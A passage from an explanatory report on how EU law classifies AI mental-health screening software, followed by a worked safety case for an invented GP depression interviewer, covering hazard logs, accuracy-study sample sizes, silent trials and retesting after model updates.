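The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), covers software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis. All three versions suggest diagnoses, so they would probably be medical devices, though a note-taking tool that only wrote summaries might not be. The European rules have no exemption like the American one for software whose reasoning a clinician can review.

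Almost all medical device software belongs in Class IIa or higher, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. As in Britain, that class requires a review by an independent body. The regulation's Rule 11, which classifies software, puts a product in a higher class if decisions based on it could cause serious harm or death. The note-taker's manufacturer could argue for Class IIa because a clinician has examined the patient. The self-assessment app might tell a suicidal person that nothing is wrong, with no clinician to correct it, so its manufacturer should expect pressure for a higher class.

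Rule 11 may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to it and other parts of the regulation in December 2025. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports that the Commission wants to match the class of software to its clinical risk and avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients. Solicitors Journal predicts little practical difference for software. The amendments were still a proposal in March, when the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described them.

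### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a listed field, such as employment or education, or because it is a regulated product or part of one. Medical software that needs an independent review counts as a regulated product, so all three versions would normally be high-risk. The duties listed by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy, but none of them sets a minimum sensitivity for a depression screener.

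The EU postponed most of these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The table shows the current dates.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed fields | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

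The first row already matters for the intake interviewer and the self-assessment app. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, confirms that the amendments did not defer the duty to disclose AI interactions. The other two dates depend on the product. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* gives August 2028 for most AI-enabled medical devices. But biometrics is one of the listed fields, so a product that inferred emotions from a patient's voice might also have to meet the December 2027 date.

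The delay is partly due to late technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A developer starting now has to decide for itself what adequate accuracy and human oversight mean for a psychiatric interview.

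Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for some systems already on the market when the duties begin. It generally lasts until the manufacturer makes a significant change to the design. For software built on a language model that another company regularly replaces, the length of the grace period may depend largely on whether a new model counts as such a change.

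The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices are due in 2028 but could still change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving devices to a category where those duties do not apply directly. In May 2026 the Parliament and the member states decided not to make that move in the AI amendments, Gleiss Lutz reports. But the law firm Taylor Wessing expects the pending revision of the device rules to settle how those rules overlap with the AI Act.

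### The three versions compared

The state column covers Illinois, Nevada and Colorado only. Other states may have no comparable law.

| | US device law | State law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Note-taker** | Exempt if it meets all four criteria; a suicide alert would be a device function. **Unsettled:** whether an unfaithful explanation fails the fourth criterion | Summaries probably lawful in all three states, with conditions. Suggested diagnoses probably lawful in Colorado after review, probably unlawful in Nevada. **Unsettled:** whether they "detect mental states" in Illinois | Medical device, probably Class IIa; high-risk duties from August 2028. **Unsettled:** the overlap between device law and the AI Act |
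| **Intake interviewer** | Suicide alerts and advice to patients are device functions. **Unsettled:** whether the report to the clinician can be exempt | Unlawful in Nevada, and in Illinois for psychologists and other licensed professionals. In Colorado, questionnaires are lawful, but free-form interviews need a clinician present. **Unsettled:** psychiatrists in Illinois | Medical device, at least Class IIa; must already disclose that it is AI; high-risk duties from August 2028. **Unsettled:** whether missed suicide risk puts it in a higher class |
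| **Self-assessment app** | Device, probably needing De Novo review. **Unsettled:** which low-risk patient tools the FDA will leave alone | Unlawful in Illinois and Nevada. **Unsettled:** whether naming a disorder implies equivalence to a professional's services in Colorado | Medical device, at least Class IIa and possibly higher; must already disclose that it is AI; high-risk duties from August 2028. **Unsettled:** its exact class |

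## An assurance case worked through for one product

None of these laws sets a minimum sensitivity for an AI interviewer, so a developer has to decide what is safe enough and persuade clinics to agree. An assurance case sets out the reasoning as claims, evidence for each claim, and arguments for why the evidence supports that claim. Manufacturers in healthcare, nuclear power and the car industry use such cases to show regulators that their products meet certification standards, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025).

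Suppose a developer claims that its interviewer misses few depressed patients, and the evidence is a study in which it flagged 230 of 245 depressed patients. The argument might be that the study's patients resembled the clinic's, and that the clinicians who made the reference diagnoses had not seen the software's results. If the study excluded people who had trouble typing, the count is still correct, but it doesn't support the claim for a clinic that treats such people. This gap is easier to find when the developer has written the argument down.

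### ISO 14971 and DCB0129

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Under it, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and checks throughout the product's life that the controls work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current, third edition in 2019 and confirmed it in March 2025. Manufacturers have to set criteria for acceptable risk, but ISO does not specify the level. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard even if one accepted a screener that misses 5% of cases and the other accepted one that misses 30%.

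In June, ISO (2026) published a companion document on machine learning that excludes devices using large language models or generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls this boundary "leaky", because a language model restricted to choosing between fixed labels does the same job as the classifiers the document covers. ISO also tells manufacturers to consider sample size and declining performance, but doesn't explain how to calculate the sample size or detect the decline.

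In England, the standard DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it. The manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer and keeps a hazard log of each way the product could harm a patient. It also writes a clinical safety case report to argue that the product is safe enough. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the log to track each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version numbers or dates.

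The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not deal adequately with AI, and a consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026. For now, NHS bodies need only "have regard to" the standards. Recent legal changes would allow revised versions to be binding, including on IT suppliers.

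### The product and its intended use

This section uses an invented AI interviewer for general practices in England as its example. The targets are also invented, and a real developer would have to agree targets with clinicians and patients.

**Intended use.** In the three days before a routine GP appointment, adults type answers to the software's questions. The software asks about the nine DSM symptoms of depression, how long they have lasted and how they affect daily life. It also asks about past mania, bereavement, physical illness, medication, alcohol, drugs and suicidal thoughts. The GP receives one of three results (flagged, not flagged or not enough evidence), the full transcript with relevant passages marked, and a list of topics the interview left unresolved. The GP sees every patient and makes any diagnosis.

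The product is not for people under 18, people already receiving treatment for depression, or anyone whom staff know to be at risk of suicide. It works only in English. People who are excluded or who decline to use it keep their appointments, and the practice must not use a result to cancel, postpone or shorten anyone's appointment.

The safety case depends heavily on that last rule, so the practice needs its own safety case under DCB0160, covering how its staff use the product.

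### The hazard log

Developers often find hazards in workshops, where clinicians and engineers work through what could go wrong. A first version of the log might contain these six entries.

| Hazard | Cause | Harm | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed depression | The interviewer accepts a vague answer, or the patient hides symptoms | The GP is reassured and does not ask | A rule-based program checks that every required topic has a clear answer; the GP records an impression before seeing the result | Medium: the GP may miss the same people |
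| No response to a suicidal remark | The software misreads it, or nobody is on duty | Injury or death | Interviews open only when a named clinician is on duty, with a second as backup; the GP asks again at the appointment | High, because the harm is so severe |
| Invented content in the report | The model infers something the patient did not say | A wrong diagnosis or record | A rule-based program copies quotations directly from the transcript | Low for quotations, medium for the conclusions drawn from them |
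| Missed history of mania | The patient does not recognise a past episode | The GP prescribes an antidepressant that could trigger mania | Fixed questions, which the GP repeats before prescribing | Medium |
| More missed cases in one group | The tests included too few people from that group | Unequal care | Separate accuracy results for each main group | Unknown for small groups |
| Worse results after an update | The supplier replaces the language model | More missed cases, which staff may not notice | A fixed version, retesting and a way to return to the old version | Medium: the supplier may withdraw the old version |

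Under ISO 14971, manufacturers weigh the remaining risk against the expected benefit. To estimate the risk from missed depression, suppose the software interviews 10,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 are depressed, and has a sensitivity of 95%. It would miss 50 of the depressed patients. If GPs working alone recognise 47% of cases, as in the meta-analysis described earlier, they would have recognised about 24 of those 50. At worst, every GP trusts the software completely and those 24 people go unrecognised because of it.

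GPs alone would have missed 530 people, and the software would flag about 500 of them. On these figures the benefit could be much larger than the harm, but only if GPs act on the flags and the patients get treatment that helps. The calculation also assumes that the software and GPs make mistakes independently of each other.

The safety officer should update the log as people use the product. If a patient writes "I've let the allotment go" and the interviewer doesn't ask why, the officer should record the incident, have the developer add similar remarks to the tests, and reassess the risk of missed depression.

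### Six claims, and what would disprove them

The developer should set the targets before collecting the data. In this table, a "lower limit" is the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result.

| Claim | Evidence | Result that stops deployment |
|---|---|---|
| It asks what it must | 300 interviews with simulated patients who mention suicide, plus others with patients who are well | Any suicidal remark that does not lead to follow-up questions and an alert |
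| It misses few cases | Diagnostic interviews with about 2,450 patients | A lower limit below 90% for sensitivity or 70% for specificity |
| It holds up across groups | At least 73 depressed people in each main group | A lower limit for sensitivity below 80% in any group |
| It gives reasons that can be checked | 300 reports compared with their transcripts, and removal tests | Invented symptoms or denials in more than 3 of the 300 reports |
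| It improves GPs' decisions | A randomised comparison with the PHQ-9 | No clear increase in correctly identified cases |
| It stays safe after updates | The relevant tests, repeated for each new version | Failure of any test that the old version passed |

The specificity target rules out software that flags nearly everyone, but it can be fairly low because every patient already has an appointment. The developer does not count an answer of "not enough evidence" as a flag when calculating sensitivity.

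Before using simulated patients to test whether the interviewer asks the right questions, the developer should check that those patients keep to their medical histories. Otherwise, a tester could blame the interviewer for missing a fact that the simulated patient had contradicted. Shi and colleagues found that their first simulated patient invented and revised its history during the interview. They replaced it with one that drew on a fixed bank of about 200 memories and mostly kept to its history.

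If all 300 suicidal remarks are answered, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1%, but only for remarks like those in the test. Evidence from real patients will be much weaker. If 1% of the 2,450 people in the accuracy study mention current suicidal thoughts, that is about 25 people, and even if the software detects every one, it could still miss up to 11% of such people in general. The safety case therefore can't rely on the software to detect suicide risk, and GPs need to ask about suicidal thoughts themselves, whatever the software's result.

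**Checkable reasons.** *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes adding evidence about explanations to the hazard log and safety case, including tests of whether predictions match "expected clinical reasoning". Such tests could reveal that a model relies on something clinically irrelevant. But testers who only read the model's written reasons would not notice an unfaithful explanation, so the developer needs removal tests too. If the product fails them, its reports can still include quotations, but not as reasons for the result.

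### How many people the accuracy study needs

The usual formula for the number of depressed people needed to estimate sensitivity is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²,

where *p* is the expected sensitivity, *d* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 0.95 and a margin of 0.05,

*n* = 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 73.

At a base rate of 10%, the developer would need about 730 people to find 73 who are depressed. About half of samples that size would contain fewer than 73 depressed people.

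The formula uses the normal approximation, which treats the uncertainty as a symmetrical bell curve. This works poorly near 100%, where the result depends on only a few misses. If the software finds 69 of 73 depressed people, the formula gives a range of about 89% to 100%. An exact method, which uses the probability of each possible number of misses, gives 87% to 98%. Its lower limit is about 8 percentage points below the observed sensitivity, compared with 5 for the formula.

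A lower limit of 90% therefore requires more cases. It also requires a margin for chance, because a product with a true sensitivity of 95% will often score slightly lower in a study.

| Aim | Depressed people | Total at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% within 5 points, by the normal approximation | 73 | 730 |
| Exact lower limit of 90% if the study finds 95% | 141 | 1,410 |
| More than an 80% chance of reaching that limit if the true sensitivity is 95% | 245 | 2,450 |

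With 245 depressed people, the software passes if it misses no more than 15.

Each subgroup needs its own 73 cases, or about 730 people, even for the rough estimate. One person can count towards several subgroups, such as women and people over 65. But if a subgroup makes up 5% of the practice's patients, the developer would have to recruit about 14,600 people as they arrived to include 730 from it, so recruiting specifically from that subgroup is more realistic.

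Requiring a lower limit of 90% for sensitivity would be too strict for a group with 73 cases. It would allow only two misses, so a product with a true sensitivity of 95% would fail about 71% of the time. A limit of 80% would allow seven misses, and the same product would pass about 97% of the time. Some products that are noticeably worse for that group would also pass, so the developer should keep collecting data after release.

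The SCID is the reference standard, but its raters sometimes disagree, so even a perfect screener would have a measured sensitivity of no more than about 91% at this base rate. A product judged against one SCID per patient would almost certainly fail, however good it was.

The developer could have two clinicians interview each patient separately, and a third interview any patient they disagree about. If the clinicians' errors are independent, a perfect screener would then score about 98% or more. The developer should not reserve the third clinician for cases where the software disagrees with the first diagnosis, because that would correct only the clinicians' errors that lower the software's score.

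Two SCIDs for each of 2,450 people would take between 2,450 and 9,800 hours. A small company might reasonably choose a lower target or interview only a sample of the people the software cleared, as in the audits described earlier. Sampling would save time but make the estimate less precise.

### From laboratory tests to routine use

The studies should begin where mistakes can do the least harm. Laboratory tests with simulated patients come first, followed by a silent trial, in which the software assesses real patients as they arrive but their clinicians do not see the results.

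Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, show why this step is worth the time. They trained software to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. In the original test, the software scored 0.90 on a measure of how well it ranked obstructed kidneys above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the silent trial, it scored 0.50. It flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

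The main cause of the problem was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were not. The researchers had first suspected the new patients' ages or which kidney was affected, but adjusting for both barely helped. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85. After the researchers retrained the software, it scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial. An AI interviewer could fail for an equally mundane reason, such as patients typing much shorter answers on their phones than they did in the tests.

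*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the software's output against what was clinically true at the site. No formal guidelines existed for these trials, but a project called CANAIRI is now developing some, according to the University of Adelaide.

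A silent trial of an AI interviewer can't be completely silent, because the patient has to talk to it. Patients may find the questions upsetting or assume that their GP will read the answers. The researchers should tell them beforehand that the GP will not see the result. A clinician still has to respond if a patient mentions suicide. The interview could also change what patients say in the SCID afterwards, so the researchers should randomise the order of the two.

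In the next stage, supervised use, a few GPs see the results while another clinician reads every transcript the same day. This stage shows how GPs respond to the software, how long they take and where the process fails. The developer can still change the product, but should settle on a fixed version before the randomised comparison.

That comparison should test the interviewer against the PHQ-9, which costs almost nothing. Suppose GPs correctly identify 65% of depressed patients when they have a PHQ-9 score, and the developer hopes to raise this to 75%. An 80% chance of detecting the improvement would require about 330 depressed people in each arm, or 6,600 patients in all. GPs might learn from the AI reports and ask better questions of patients in the other arm, so randomising whole practices would be better, though it would require even more patients.

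After release, the practice reports incidents and audits patients who were cleared. It also needs to decide in advance who can switch the product off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how healthcare organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

### Retesting after an update

An update can affect how the interviewer asks questions, how it scores the answers, or both. The developer can test scoring by running the new version on the transcripts from the accuracy study. Suppose the old version flagged 233 of the 245 depressed people, and the new one misses nine of those 233 but flags four of the other 12, for a total of 228. A net loss of five could easily be due to chance, but clinicians can read the nine transcripts and look for a common cause.

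To test the new version's questions, the developer has to repeat the interviews with simulated patients and then run a shorter silent trial alongside the old version. The developer should also compare the share of patients each version flags and reset the threshold if necessary.

According to NSF, the new ISO guidance says manufacturers should define triggers for retraining, criteria for returning to an earlier version, and a schedule for monitoring performance. They should also track versions of the model and its test data. The guidance excludes language models, but the developer of an AI interviewer could usefully adopt all these practices. The developer would also need a contract that bars the supplier from replacing the model without notice.

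Speakers at the FDA's hearing in November 2025 disagreed about who should do the retesting. Two presenters from MIT wanted the agency to require an interface through which independent researchers could test each product. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, thought developers should do the testing and the FDA should audit their methods. Independent testing is more credible, but outsiders may lack the patient data needed to measure missed cases, so a developer would do well to allow both.

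### What researchers should report

Reporting guidelines list what a published study should contain so that readers can judge it. Different guidelines cover different stages of testing, and several may apply to one study.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items for studies that develop or evaluate language models. Researchers should report the model's name, version and last training date, and how they wrote the prompts and chose the settings and thresholds. They should also state the intended use, the level of human oversight and the results of any update. Researchers often leave these details out. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies and found that none published its full prompts and only one cited TRIPOD-LLM.

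**STARD-AI** applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as the silent trial. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended an older checklist, STARD 2015, to cover AI. According to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, researchers following STARD 2015 should define the test and the reference standard, give the timing of each, and include a diagram of how patients moved through the study. For an AI interviewer, the diagram should include everyone who declined, dropped out or got no result.

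DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in which the software affects real patients' care. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. The items focus on safety, usefulness on a small scale, how people work with the software, and preparation for larger trials. The guideline treats both patients and clinicians as study participants, because clinicians' experience affects the results. A comparison group is optional at this stage.

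DECIDE-AI leaves out the interpretability of the software's output and users' trust in it because the guideline's experts knew of no generally accepted way to measure either. A developer could therefore follow the guideline completely without testing whether the software's explanations are faithful or whether GPs trust it too much. CONSORT-AI, a separate guideline, covers the randomised comparison.

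### When a safety file becomes paperwork

A developer could complete the hazard log, follow every reporting guideline and still sell a dangerous product. The people who write the safety case usually want the product approved, so they may choose hazards they can control and tests they expect to pass. A long safety case can also hide its weak points. *LLMs as Judges* notes that assurance cases often run to several hundred pages, which people still review mostly by hand.

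Outside checks may be weak too. In NHS England's focus groups on DCB0129 and DCB0160, participants consistently judged the current means of ensuring compliance insufficient. NSF warns that a well-formatted file citing the ISO guidance at every clause may not survive serious scrutiny. Vasey and colleagues likewise say that following their own checklist does not show that a study used good methods.

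Even so, the focus groups all wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, with stricter rules where the risk is high and more flexibility elsewhere. Without a safety case, the developer would still make these judgements, but a clinic would have no record of them to challenge.

Some measures make an empty safety case easier to spot. The developer can register its stopping results before each study, so that it can't lower a target after seeing the data. The clinic can pay an independent clinician and a statistician to look for failures, and give them the transcripts as well as the report. Each control in the hazard log should have a test that could show it doesn't work, such as a test alert to the clinician on duty.

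Language models could help with the review, and *LLMs as Judges* proposes having them check assurance cases against written criteria. They might quickly find a claim with no evidence attached, but they could not verify whether the clinicians in the accuracy study were really unaware of the product's results.

If thousands of patients have used an AI interviewer for a year and nobody has added a hazard to the log, revised a risk or recorded an incident, the most likely explanation is that nobody is checking for problems. The contract should let the clinic switch the product off without the developer's consent, because a result that calls for stopping use is useless if the only people who can act on it would lose money by doing so.
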